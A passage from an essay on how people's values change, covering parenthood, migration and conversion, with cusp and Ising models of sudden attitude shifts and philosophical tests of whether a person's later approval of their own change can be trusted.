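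A more radical objection is that the later self may not be the same person in the sense that matters for self-interest. Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, whose case a later section describes, thought this about his own future. The philosopher Rebecca Chan distinguishes literal identity from *practical identity*, the commitments and goals that give a person reasons to act. Someone who acquires new core preferences may still be the same individual but have a different practical identity. Chan applies this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is in a person's interest because the reward is infinite. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else in the practical sense, the unbeliever would not receive the reward. A woman who thought of her future as a parent in this way would have no self-interested reason to give her later self any weight, so parenthood would score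 4.

### How much do parenthood and migration change values?

The example assumes that the later parent values parenthood at 14. To find out whether real people's values change that much, researchers would have to measure them before and after. Paul mostly relies on common experience, such as fathers who say they changed when they first saw or held their baby. In a note, she mentions sociological evidence that having a child can make people value parenthood when they would not have before, but she does not cite a study. Pettigrew cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi, who suggests that emigrants' values move closer to those of their new society.

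Neither Paul's article nor Pettigrew's essay gives an effect size, so we can't compare the changes in their examples with the modest ones measured in the Hong Kong converts. The size matters because "my values changed" could describe either a complete reordering or a shift that only a large survey would detect.

The surveys of parents that Paul discusses in detail are about happiness. Parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average than people without children. Those whose children have grown up and left are about as satisfied as people who never had any. One analysis grouped parents by income, sex, education and several other characteristics, and found no group with higher emotional well-being than non-parents. The results are mixed, however. A 2013 study found that fathers were more satisfied with life than men without children, while mothers were no more satisfied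 than other women.

These figures do not measure values. A mother can be exhausted and less satisfied with her life than before, and still care about her child more than anything else. She might also be happier than before and still have the same values she had at 20. Most of the figures compare parents with people who have no children, so they also can't show how much becoming a parent changed anyone's happiness.

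A good test of whether having a child or emigrating changes people's values would need a panel study that starts before any participant has done either and includes similar people who never do. People who decide to have children may already care more about family, and emigrants may choose a country whose values they share.

Even a well-designed study could mislead if it measured the wrong thing. Schwartz's questionnaire measures broad values such as benevolence and security. A man who has always put his family first may become devoted to a newborn daughter, reorganize his life around her, and give the same answers as before. His core preferences have changed by Paul's definition, because they now concern someone who did not previously exist, but his values are the same by Schwartz's. Small changes in questionnaire scores would therefore not refute Paul, but they would show that parenthood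 can transform a person's life without a value jump.

Parenthood and migration may also change people at different speeds. If fathers' reports are accurate, some of the change from parenthood comes with the birth itself. An emigrant's move is just as sudden, but if Bardi is right that values change to fit the surroundings, the emigrant's values may change gradually over years. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists whether such transformations are sudden or gradual as an open question, and notes that researchers may need to follow people over time to answer it. It also says that studies of identity have paid remarkably little attention to transformative experiences in adulthood.

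Researchers have had more success with experiences they can schedule. They have given people psychedelic drugs in the laboratory and recorded new knowledge and personal change afterwards, and they have questioned people at festivals during the experience. But people who volunteer for a drug trial or go to a festival may already hope for a change. So may the participants in a study of extreme sports that Randell quotes, all of whom reported positive changes, including changes in values and identity. People who tried the sport and gave it up unchanged would probably not have taken part, and the participants were describing their earlier selves from memory, as converts do.

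A panel study of parents could also provide one of the numbers Pettigrew's method needs. In the example, *p* is the probability that a person who does not want a child will come to value parenthood at 14. If researchers surveyed people like her before and after they became parents, and found that only half had changed this much, parenthood would score at most 9. She should then stay childless even if her present self had no weight.

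## Why a gradual pressure can produce a sudden change

A birth takes a day, so it would not be strange if it changed a parent within a day. Théodore Jouffroy's loss of faith is harder to explain, because the pressure on his faith seems to have built up gradually, but he lost it in a single night, or at least it felt that way to him.

Mathematical models can show how gradual pressure might produce a sudden change. In these models, a person's current attitude helps to sustain itself, so pressure can build for years with little visible effect before the attitude shifts. Most of the models concern attitudes to a single issue, such as abortion or vaccination, so applying them to values is an extrapolation.

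### Beliefs that support each other

Suppose a churchgoer has ten beliefs and feelings about her church, for example that God answers prayer, that the minister is honest and that the services comfort her. Each supports each of the others with a strength of 0.1, so each has a total support of 0.9. Now suppose doubt presses equally on all ten. At a strength of 0.5, or even 0.8, it changes nothing. Just above 0.9, one belief gives way and starts to count against the other nine, whose support drops to 0.7, well below the pressure. When a second gives way, support for the rest drops to 0.5, and soon all ten have gone.

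A weaker doubt can have the same effect if something else starts the collapse. If a scandal turned three of the ten beliefs at once, each of the remaining seven would have a support of only 0.3, and a doubt of 0.5 would turn them too.

The change is also hard to undo. Once all ten beliefs have turned against the church, they support each other. Removing the doubt would not restore her faith, because that would now take a push of more than 0.9 in the church's favour. Scientists call this *hysteresis*, which means that the pressure must fall well below the level that caused the switch before the switch reverses.

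William James similarly compared a system of ideas to a weakened building that habit keeps standing. The network also gives a reason to expect the ideas to collapse together.

### The cusp equation

Psychologists often describe this kind of change with the *cusp equation*, which comes from a branch of mathematics called catastrophe theory. The psychologist Han van der Maas explains it in a textbook, the Santa Fe Institute's *Complex systems research in Psychology*:

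d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *bx* − *x*³

Here *x* is the person's attitude, which is negative on one side of an issue, positive on the other, and zero when neutral. The left side, d*x*/d*t*, is the speed at which the attitude changes. The pressure, *a*, combines everything that inclines the person to one side, such as new information, political or religious background and personal experience. The involvement, *b*, is how much the issue matters to them. When *b* is positive, the term *bx* pushes the attitude further towards the side it is already on, and −*x*³ stops it from becoming ever more extreme. The attitude settles where the three terms add up to zero.

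For a person with an involvement of 3, the table shows where their attitude settles as the pressure slowly rises from −2 to 2 and then slowly falls again.

| Pressure *a* | Attitude as *a* rises | Attitude as *a* falls |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 1, then jumps to −2 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1, then jumps to 2 | 2 |

As the pressure rises, the attitude moves slowly from −2 to −1. The other two terms, 3*x* − *x*³, oppose the rise with a strength of at most 2, which they reach when *x* is −1. Any pressure above 2 therefore pushes the attitude past −1, and it does not settle until it reaches the positive side, at about 2. Lowering the pressure to 1, or even to 0, does not bring it back. The person returns to the negative side only when the pressure has fallen to −2.

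Suppose that the pressure rises by 0.1 a year and that attitudes adjust to it much faster than it changes. The attitude then moves by one unit over forty years, and by three more almost at once. Someone who measured the attitude over those forty years and assumed it would keep changing at the same average pace would have expected the next three units to take another 120 years. The jump would reverse only after the pressure had fallen at the same rate for forty years.

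Even a jump takes some time. If the pressure stops rising at 2.01, the attitude moves at a speed of only 0.01 as it passes −1, but at 2.01 as it passes 0. A person could therefore stay close to their old attitude for a while after the change became inevitable.

For any positive *b*, the jumps happen where 27*a*² = 4*b*³. People who care more about an issue have a higher *b*, so in the model they withstand more pressure before their attitude jumps, and the jump is larger. When *b* is 1, the attitude jumps from −0.58 to 1.15 at a pressure of about 0.38. When *b* is 6, it jumps from −1.4 to 2.8 at a pressure of about 5.7.

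If *b* is zero or negative, there is no jump. Each level of pressure produces exactly one attitude, so the attitude retraces its path when the pressure is reversed. With *b* at −3, a pressure of 2 produces an attitude of only 0.6, which fades to neutral when the pressure stops. The textbook's analogy for the two cases is a business card held upright. A push from the side bends the card a little, and it springs back. If someone also presses down on the card, it bows to one side and stays there until a strong enough push from that side makes it snap across.

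A person can also jump because their involvement falls. Suppose that *a* is 1, which favours the positive side, but a highly involved person stays on the negative side at −1.53. If their involvement drops from 3 to below about 1.89, the negative position disappears and they cross over, although the pressure has not changed. A believer who has found good reasons to leave her religion might stay while it is the centre of her life, and leave after a few busy years in which she thought about it less.

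The Santa Fe Institute textbook also distinguishes neutrality from ambivalence. A neutral person does not care much, while an ambivalent person cares a great deal but faces balanced, opposing pressures and may swing between the extremes. Augustine was ambivalent in this sense, since he longed for chastity but kept putting it off.

### From a network to the cusp

On its own, the cusp is a guess about the form attitude change takes. *The polarization within and across individuals* (Van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp, 2020) gave it a better foundation by introducing the *hierarchical Ising opinion model*. Physicists use the Ising model to explain magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. In the opinion model, the beliefs, feelings and behaviours that make up one person's attitude take the place of atoms. The model is hierarchical because each person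 is a network of these elements within a larger social network.

Each time a belief in this kind of network comes up for revision, it flips at random with probability 1/(1 + e^(*βE*)), where *E* is the inconsistency that flipping would add and *β* is the attention the person is paying to the issue. In a network of ten beliefs like the churchgoer's, with no outside pressure, flipping one belief against the other nine adds 1.8 to the inconsistency. The chance that it flips at each revision is then 46 per cent at an attention of 0.1 and 3 per cent at an attention of 2.

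A chapter of the same textbook, the Santa Fe Institute's *Psychological Network Models*, simulates this network at both levels of attention. When attention is low, the ten beliefs vary almost independently, so their sum is usually near neutral, and all ten agree only about 0.3 per cent of the time. When attention is high, all ten agree about 72 per cent of the time, on one side or the other. This may explain the *mere thought effect*, in which people's attitudes become more extreme when they simply think about an issue for longer.

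To get from the network to the cusp, suppose that every belief is connected equally to all the others, and replace each belief's neighbours by their average, *m*. If *τ* is the outside pressure and *J* is the total support that a belief can get from the others, the average changes like this:

d*m*/d*t* = tanh(*β*(*τ* + *Jm*)) − *m*

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. For small numbers, tanh(*u*) is close to *u* − *u*³/3. If the attitude is near neutral and the pressure is weak, we can therefore leave out the smallest terms and write:

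d*m*/d*t* ≈ *βτ* + (*βJ* − 1)*m* − (*βJ*)³*m*³/3

This is the cusp equation, apart from the scale of the last term. The pressure *a* is *βτ*, and *b* is *βJ* − 1, which is positive only when attention, *β*, is greater than 1/*J*. In the ten-belief network *J* is 0.9, so the critical level of attention is about 1.1. The person's attitude changes smoothly below that level and can jump above it. In a summary of the paper, van der Maas describes the networks as behaving "either discretely or continuously" depending on involvement.

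Real beliefs are not all connected equally, but the result does not require them to be. The Santa Fe Institute chapter describes simulations in which networks with missing connections, connections of different strengths and even some negative ones still behaved much like the cusp.

The chapter uses attention and involvement interchangeably, although attention can change in seconds or minutes and involvement over weeks or months. If *b* is attention, the same person could be impossible to persuade in the middle of an argument but open to persuasion that evening, when they are thinking about something else.

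Attention may also hide doubts. In another simulation, Dalege and van der Maas gave each belief a small leaning for or against. At moderate attention, the simulated person's beliefs reflected these leanings, but at high attention the influence of the other beliefs overrode them. If people are like this, a questionnaire that made believers think hard about their faith could miss doubts that were about to undermine it. This is a possible mechanism for the hidden preparation that James suspected behind sudden conversions, though it is no easier to observe in past converts than the preparation itself.

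Connections between beliefs can also grow stronger with use. In a version of the model that learns, two beliefs that often agree come to support each other more, which raises *J* in the equation above. The attitude then needs less attention to stay consistent. A long-held commitment would therefore be harder to shift than a new one, and would move further if it did shift.

### Other people

The churchgoer's doubt rises steadily because of outside causes. But most people's doubts and enthusiasms come partly from the people around them, who are also changing.

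*Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades* (2021) describes a model in which people pay more attention to an issue as their opinion on it grows stronger, and the extra attention strengthens the opinion further. The group stays close to neutral while outside input is below a certain level. Once a slight increase takes the input past that level, the group changes suddenly as a cascade of opinion spreads through it, even if only a few people received the input.

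How often people meet also matters. *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) simulates people who move between places and influence whoever they find there. If the same number of people meet in half as many places, and nothing else changes, their influence on one another doubles. This fits sociologists' findings on intensive contact with believers and on isolated militant cells.

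Involvement may fade if nobody renews it. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025) describes a simpler model in which people with extreme opinions return to neutral at a steady rate as their involvement decays, so some people are always in the middle. As in the hierarchical Ising model, polarization increases when people have more connections.

Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024), in *Networks of Beliefs*, connect the individual and the group through what people think others believe. They describe three kinds of dissonance, or lack of fit:

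- *Personal dissonance* is between a person's own beliefs. For example, someone may think that vaccines are effective but also dangerous.
- *Social dissonance* is between a person's beliefs and what they think other people believe.
- *External dissonance* is between what they think other people believe and what those people actually believe.

Dissonance changes a person's beliefs only if they feel it, and they feel it only if they pay attention to it. A voter who attends to personal dissonance will bring her opinion of a candidate into line with her moral and economic views, while one who attends to social dissonance will bring it into line with what she thinks her friends believe. The same doubt could therefore affect two people quite differently, depending on which kind of dissonance they attend to.

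Dalege and colleagues tested their assumptions and predictions in two surveys, of 973 and 669 people, and report that both surveys supported them. They found that differences in attention were associated with differences in how consistent people's beliefs were. This is evidence for the mechanism, because the cusp depends on attention making beliefs more consistent. But beliefs could become more consistent gradually, so the findings are not evidence that anyone's attitude changed suddenly.

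### Separate thresholds for radicalizing and calming

*A Bistable Belief Dynamics Model for Radicalization within Sectarian Conflict* (Chuang, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2018) builds hysteresis into a model of conflict between two sects. People live on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Each person's belief is a number from −1 to 1, and each person is also either radical or not. In the model, a radical is someone who cannot tolerate very different beliefs. This separates radicalization from strength of belief, so a zealot may be tolerant and a lukewarm believer intolerant.

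A person's tension comes from differences in belief with their eight neighbours. Each neighbour adds the square of the difference, multiplied by a sensitivity. The sensitivity is normally 0.03 between two people who are not radical, and 0.6 if either of them is. A person becomes radical only when their tension rises above 1, and stops being radical only when it falls below 0.1.

Suppose that someone at one extreme has eight neighbours at the other. Each squared difference is 4, so if nobody is radical the tension is 8 × 0.03 × 4, or 0.96, just too little to radicalize anyone. If one of the eight is radical, that neighbour contributes 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, and the total rises to 3.24. The person becomes radical and is then more sensitive to everybody, so a single neighbour whose belief differs from theirs by more than about 0.41 is enough to keep them radical.

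With these numbers, conflict cannot start unless there is already at least one radical, because people can cause at most 0.96 tension without one. Once conflict starts, it is very hard to stop.

Chuang and colleagues also added to their simulation an institution, such as a government, that promotes a particular belief. It calms people whose beliefs are close to the one it promotes and increases the tension of everyone else. In some conditions it reduced radicalization until the population came to agree, and in others it made radicalization spread further. They suggest, only as a possibility, that separating the two sects may sometimes be the better policy, which would be a drastic conclusion to draw from simulated people on a grid.

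The two models differ on what happens when the pressure goes away. In the cusp with an involvement of 3, a person who has switched stays switched at zero pressure, and switches back only after a strong push in the opposite direction. If this model describes militants better, removing their grievances will not be enough. In Chuang's model, a person with no tension always becomes calm, so removing grievances will work, but only if hardly any are left. Chuang and colleagues point to Northern Ireland, where in 1993 some scholars saw no end to the conflict, a year before the IRA ceasefire and five years before the Good Friday Agreement. This example shows that a society can calm down quickly, but not where the thresholds were or whether individual militants had changed their minds.

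### Two peaks in a survey

Cusp models are easiest to test with a single survey of many people. If involvement makes the middle unstable, uninvolved people should cluster around neutral, while involved people should divide into two groups with few in between. The Santa Fe Institute textbook gives an example from data on attitudes to demobilization that Stouffer and colleagues published in 1949. Answers formed a single peak in the middle among people who did not feel strongly, and two peaks among those who did.

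Hoffstadt and colleagues tested the idea much more broadly in *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (2025). They used five large representative surveys from 79 countries, covering general political orientation and attitudes to the European Union and COVID-19 vaccines. People who were more involved tended to have more extreme attitudes. The other predictions of the hierarchical Ising model held for vaccines, but for political orientation and the EU, involvement either had no effect or went with patterns that contradicted the model.

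The link with extremity could have a different explanation, since people may get involved in an issue because they already have a strong opinion about it. The model's failures are more informative. Vaccination was a specific and urgent question, while political orientation is a broad outlook made up of many attitudes, and is the closest of the three to a value. If the model works only for specific questions, we may not learn much from it about sudden value change.

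One answer is that some involved people, such as committed centrists, have a stable position in the middle. The basic Ising model cannot represent this, but the Santa Fe Institute chapter describes a version in which each belief can also be neutral, so an involved person can settle at either extreme or between them. This version is more realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers could choose the two-state version when a survey shows two peaks and the three-state version when it does not.

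Critics have made similar complaints about catastrophe theory since the 1970s. In 1977 Zahler and Sussmann argued in *Nature* that its applications to psychology and social science were untestable and often wrong. The textbook replies that a model cannot be both, and that researchers now have statistical methods for fitting the cusp to data. It concedes that psychologists tend to change their theories when results contradict them, and that some older fitting methods counted people in the unstable middle as evidence for the cusp when they are evidence against it.

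Even two clear peaks would not show that any individual had jumped. A country might have two peaks because half of its people grew up on each side of a question and never changed their minds. Fast but continuous changes can also produce two peaks. With *b* at 0, the cusp equation has no jump, but the attitude moves from −0.46 to 0.46 as the pressure rises from −0.1 to 0.1. If the pressure moved through that range quickly, a survey would find very few people in between.

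A fast continuous change looks the same as a true jump unless the pressure stops halfway. If it does, a person who is changing continuously stays at an intermediate attitude, while a person in the middle of a jump keeps moving until they reach one side or the other. Predicting the effect of a pause therefore requires knowing which kind of change is under way.

### Following people through a switch

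Researchers have shown hysteresis most clearly in perception, where they can control the pressure. In one experiment, Ploeger and colleagues showed people two pairs of lights that flashed alternately at opposite corners of a rectangle, so that they seemed to move either up and down or from side to side. As the rectangle slowly became taller or wider, people switched from seeing one motion to the other, and in both directions they switched later than the rectangle's shape alone would predict. To rule out the possibility that people were just slow to report the switch, the researchers had them answer only after each trial and used trials of different lengths to work out when it had happened.

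Converts may also notice or report a change late, but nobody can run this experiment on them, because it would require slowly raising and lowering the pressure to convert several times with the same person.

The Santa Fe Institute textbook describes a patient whom researchers followed through a sudden change in mood, rather than values, while the patient gradually came off antidepressants. The patient rated their symptoms every week, and neither the patient nor the researchers knew when the dose was being reduced. A statistical test found a jump towards depression at 18 weeks that was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.005). This is good evidence that a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect in a person's mental life, but it comes from only one patient, and a time series alone cannot distinguish a jump from a fast continuous change.

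According to the textbook, a lot of anecdotal evidence suggests that attitudes can change suddenly, but such changes are very hard to capture in repeated measurements. Large shifts of opinion are rare, so researchers would need to question many people often, and for years, to catch a few. The panel studies of converts followed the same people, but their questionnaires were much too far apart to capture a sudden change.

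### From single attitudes to values

The cusp model might describe a change of attitude well even when the person's values stay the same, as when a donor switches charities.

There is some reason to think values behave similarly. Dalege and colleagues count moral and other values among the beliefs in a person's network. In Schwartz's theory, values support and oppose each other, much as beliefs do in the Ising model, which can still jump when some connections are negative. If a person gave up security, tradition might lose support and self-direction might gain it. However, Schwartz's structure describes which values are compatible, not how quickly a change in one would affect the others.

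Values may also be more stable than ordinary attitudes. *Opinion polarization in human communities can emerge as a natural consequence* (2022) assumes that beliefs close to a person's identity influence many others and are harder to change. In its simulations, strengthening this difference left more people with moderate attitudes after a medium amount of exposure to news, but with enough exposure, attitudes still moved to the extremes. If values are like these central beliefs, they would be slow to change, but if they did change, many of the person's other attitudes probably would too.

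That suggests a better test would track several of a person's priorities instead of asking about one issue at a time. In a value jump, those priorities should change together within a short period and stay changed. The Hong Kong study of converts measured ten values, but we can't tell from its group averages whether any one person changed this way.

### Warning signs

If people do change in this way, there might be signs beforehand. The best known is *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a jump. In the cusp with an involvement of 3, a small disturbance fades at a rate of 3*x*² − 3. This rate is 6 at zero pressure, about 4 at a pressure of 1, about 1.2 at 1.9, and zero at 2. A person close to the jump, at a pressure of 1.9, would therefore take about five times as long to recover from a bad sermon or a persuasive argument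 as they would at zero pressure. Their attitude would also vary more from week to week and react more strongly to new information.

Most of this slowing happens late. Halfway to the threshold, recovery is still two-thirds as fast as it was at zero pressure, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Researchers would also have to measure the person several times during each recovery. If people get over a disturbance within days, yearly questionnaires will miss the slowing, however close the person is to changing.

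Researchers disagree about how useful these warning signs are. Scheffer, Delecroix and colleagues (2024) write that methods for measuring resilience from repeated observations have been "tried and tested" in a range of complex systems, and may help psychiatrists to monitor patients. The Santa Fe Institute textbook gives a less optimistic assessment. A useful warning sign has to catch most real changes without raising many false alarms, which is difficult even in simulations, where the data are much cleaner than in psychology. The textbook says it would be "fantastic" if the signs worked for relapses into depression or addiction. The theory predicts that they would also appear before a change of values, but this is not yet an established method, and people measure values less often and less reliably than mood.

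Some jumps would give no warning even if the theory is right. A shock can push a person into the new attitude before the pressure reaches its threshold, and the shock needed gets smaller as the pressure rises. In the same example, the shock has to move the attitude by 1.73 units at zero pressure, 1.18 at a pressure of 1, and 0.37 at 1.9. A bereavement or a vision might be large enough to convert someone whose old commitment was still quite stable, and nobody measuring that person's recovery from ordinary disappointments would have predicted the conversion.

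## When the changed person approves of the change

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and regard the man who asks for her consent as only his later self.

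His ideals do fade, and he asks her to consent, saying he releases her from her promise. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that giving in would betray the young man she married.

Normally, a person who has received a promise can release the promiser from it. Parfit considers exceptions, such as a smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes and then begs for one, or Odysseus tied to the mast. In those cases, addiction or temptation clouds the person's judgement. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife can consider herself bound only if he is in some sense not the man she made the promise to.

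Parfit thinks there is such a sense. On what he calls the Complex View, a person survives through connections of memory, character and intention. These can be stronger or weaker, much as a nation's connections to its past can be. Where they are weak, we can speak of successive selves, as historians speak of Anglo-Saxon and medieval England.

This might explain why the wife feels bound to the young man, but it does not show that he was right about the land. The older man approves of his change and may think he has simply grown up. She has to decide how much weight to give his approval.

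### Approval by the new values

The older man judges the change by the values he has now. If he now cares more about comfort and family property than about equality, his youthful plan will look naive to him. If he had started as a contented landowner and become a socialist, he would probably have approved of that change too.

He can't easily avoid the problem by setting his new values aside. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, imagines someone with exactly three values. Suppose they are faith, family and honesty. If she asks whether faith is worth valuing, her answer will be biased because she already values it. She could ask instead whether someone who valued only family and honesty ought to value faith, but the answer would apply to that other person, not to her.

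Approval is weak evidence that a change was good, because people tend to approve of good and bad changes alike. Suppose that 95 per cent of people whose values improve approve of the change, and so do 90 per cent of people whose values get worse. If a change was equally likely to be either, the person's approval raises the chance that it was an improvement from 50 per cent to only about 51. Regret would be more informative. If the remaining 5 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second regret the change, regret raises the chance that it was for the worse from 50 per cent to about 67. These figures are invented, but approval is weak evidence whenever nearly everyone in both groups approves.

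Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a supposedly true story about an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns, who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father might have predicted this gratitude, but that would not have justified what he did. Howard argues that predicted attitudes can help to justify such a decision only if we consider every relevant future, including those in which we choose differently. If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son would presumably have grown up glad of that, so his actual gratitude does not support breaking them.

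Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discusses a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. She can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it, but also that if she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. Harman thinks she should wait, because her life will go much better. Yet if she has the child now, her later gladness will be reasonable, because it will come from loving someone who does not exist when she decides.

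Even strong approval doesn't show that a change was for the better. In another of Harman's examples, a mother of four is only just coping, and a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if she had the child, she would be intensely glad she did, much more than she would be glad to have stopped at four.

Some public policy relies on people's later approval. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out, as a way to help people choose what is best "as judged by themselves". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the later person's judgement is not a suitable standard when the choice changes what they value. Pettigrew would replace it with his weighted sum of the values of past, present and future selves.

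### What the later self may know

People often learn from experience, and their later approval can reflect what they learned. Harman once had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film, and decided to work because she would be glad of it the next day. She thinks this was good reasoning, since working was the better option and that was why she would be glad.

Harman holds that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a reason to think it is right, but that other facts can defeat this reason. The gladness may be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. This last condition is a particular problem for sudden changes in values, because someone who has changed a great deal will often find it hard to identify with the person they would have been.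 Their approval may therefore be least reliable when the change is largest.

Some philosophers argue that if you know you will reasonably believe something later, and will be at least as well informed then as you are now, you should believe it now, much as you would trust an expert. Harman denies that the same holds for preferences. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth stays the same, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change with the people you love and with your own character.

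It therefore helps to separate what the later person has learned from what they have come to care about. Suppose the older Russian has discovered that peasants on a neighbouring estate were given land and soon lost it to moneylenders. His younger self would have wanted to know that. But if he has only discovered that he enjoys being rich, that is something his younger self foresaw and asked his wife to ignore.

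But moral learning can involve more than facts that the earlier person would have accepted as relevant. A slave owner may come to see the people he owns as his equals, although he would once have dismissed every argument for this. He judges the change by his new values, just as the Russian does. If we rejected all approval based on new values, we would have to reject his too, and we would have no reason to listen to anyone who had outgrown a prejudice. A good test of value change should count his change as an improvement without doing the same for every contented recruit to a violent group.

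### Approval before and after

One possible test is to accept a change only if the person would have approved of it beforehand and still approves afterwards. Augustine's conversion passes because he had admired chastity for years before he managed to live by it. If Acts is right, Saul's conversion fails because he had been persecuting the Christians he later joined.

The test shows whether the person's earlier and later selves agree. A woman who has always hoped to be a devoted mother, and becomes one, passes. Ullmann-Margalit's man who dreaded becoming a boring parent fails, though he ended up happy and his change seems harmless. A recruit to a violent group passes if he has admired its fighters since childhood, and a slave owner who gives up slavery fails. The test gives some protection against changes that other people impose, but it is a poor guide to whether a change is for the better.

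The result also depends on how much time separates the two selves. Suppose a man's attitude to violence moves one step a year for ten years, and he would always accept a change of one step but never a change of ten. He passes whenever we compare him with himself a year earlier, but fails when we compare him with himself ten years earlier. Someone who moved all ten steps in a month would fail at once. The test is therefore better at catching sudden jumps in values than gradual drift, even when both lead to the same place.

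### Working towards a value

Callard gives the later self authority for a different reason. She starts from a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, it is not really new. If it does not follow from them, the person did not bring it about. Either way, it seems nobody can give themselves new values.

Callard answers that a person can partly grasp a value and work to grasp it better, which she calls *aspiration*. For example, someone may suspect that there is more to classical music than they can hear. They listen, make mistakes and rely on people who know more, then gradually need less help. They judge their progress by the standards of the listener they hope to become, even though that later self does not exist yet.

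A person who is learning to value something in a new way acts on *proleptic* reasons. *Proleptic Reasons* explains that this learning can't be understood as satisfying the values the person already has, so ordinary reasoning from present desires would never lead them to the new way of valuing.

This explains moral learning better than approval by both selves does. The slave owner could have begun with slight unease about one person he owned and spent years working out what it meant. His earlier self would not have approved of his later views, but he would have reached them through his own effort.

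One woman told Stout and Dein that she had searched for months, perhaps years, before becoming a Christian, so she seems to have aspired to her faith. Ratisbonne does not seem to have aspired to his, since he agreed half as a joke to wear a medal and then had a vision. Callard accepts that a single experience in a church or at a concert can start the process, but says it is transformative only as a beginning. A value jump would therefore pass this test only if it came at the end of a long effort, or if we counted the effort that followed it.

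New parents often pass this test. According to Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, people who decide to have a child imagine parenthood, try to learn about it and watch other people's children, and the decision to go ahead is one moment in a longer process. A couple surprised by a pregnancy have less time, but they can begin to aspire before or after the birth.

The recruit is harder to exclude. He may admire the veterans, sense that he does not yet understand their devotion, and spend a year trying to share it. From the outside, this looks just like someone learning to love music. Callard holds that people can aspire only to things of real value, so nobody can aspire to be a gangster. This rules out the recruit only if we have already decided that his new devotion is worthless. Aspiration can show that a change was the person's own work, which is a good reason to respect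 it but does not make it an improvement.

### Approval of the process

Another approach is to ask people whether they approve of how they changed, not just of the result. This fits Harman's point that gladness counts for little if it depends on misleading evidence. A convert who learns that a preacher staged the miracle that persuaded him may still be glad to believe, but he has lost one reason to trust that gladness.

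New values can also affect how a person judges the process that produced them. A recruit may say that the group was right to cut him off from his family because they would have held him back. The Fratellini clown knew exactly what his father had done and blessed him for it. Converts often rebuild their life stories, so they may even approve of a process that did not happen.

We can reduce this bias by asking whether the person would accept the same method if someone with opposite aims used it. A convert who read both sides and talked to critics could probably say yes. Members of al-Muhajiroun would presumably not want a rival preacher's followers to trust him as completely as they trusted their own leader. The clown could consider whether a beggar may break a child's legs to collect more money.

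A process that changes someone's values can be acceptable even if it doesn't involve reasoning. Much of a new mother's love, for example, may come from hormones and from caring for the baby every day. She can know this and still be content for other parents to change in the same way, including those whose politics or religion she dislikes.

This test seems the most useful of the four for spotting manipulation, and people can apply it without first agreeing on which values are right. A fair process makes approval more credible, but it can still lead to bad values, as when someone reasons honestly from bad evidence and ends up in a violent group. A good change may also fail the test, as when a slave owner turns against slavery because of a shock that taught him nothing he could put into words.

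### A judge who has lived both ways

John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. The same idea could apply to values. The older Russian looks like the better judge because he has been both a socialist and a landowner, while his younger self had only been a socialist.

This test favours whichever values come last. If the landowner had become a socialist, he would also have lived both ways, and the test would favour socialism. Remembering an ideal is also different from still caring about it. The older man may recall every argument he used to make and no longer be moved by any of them.

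Hui and colleagues followed both people who became Christians and Protestants who left the faith, so religion has qualified judges on both sides. Counting them can't settle the matter, because the totals depend on whom the researchers recruited. It would be more useful to look for points on which both groups agreed. If converts and leavers both described a church as kind but intolerant of questions, the order of their experiences could not explain the agreement.

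Former militants can play the same role in judging a recruit's change. They know what membership is like and no longer need to defend it, although some may have a reason to please the authorities. Members who died in attacks can't be asked, so the former militants who are available may not be typical.

Hardly anyone can judge parenthood after changing in the opposite direction. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the objection that parents' testimony about the value of parenthood is unreliable because they are glad their children exist. Parents may be very reliable about what the life involves, such as tiredness or delight, but much less reliable about whether they should have chosen it.

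### Changes after psychedelics

Researchers usually have to guess what caused a change in someone's outlook. With psychedelic drugs, they can date a likely cause to the hour and question the person before and after it.

In the best-known experiment, Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave 36 volunteers a high dose of psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", and a stimulant for comparison in a separate session. Fourteen months later, 58 per cent of them ranked the psilocybin session among the five most personally meaningful experiences of their lives, and 64 per cent said it had increased their well-being or life satisfaction. In 2011, MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths reported that openness, a trait that includes interest in art and tolerance of other people's values, rose after the high dose among 52 participants in this and a later experiment. In participants who had a mystical experience,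 it was still above its original level more than a year later.

Other studies measured beliefs. Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed 866 people who were planning to take a psychedelic, and again afterwards. On average, they moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards the view that consciousness is present throughout nature. These changes lasted at least six months among those who kept responding. The researchers found a similar shift in a clinical trial that compared psilocybin with an antidepressant. However, a later study by Nayak and colleagues found that psychedelic experiences did not change whether people were atheists or believers.

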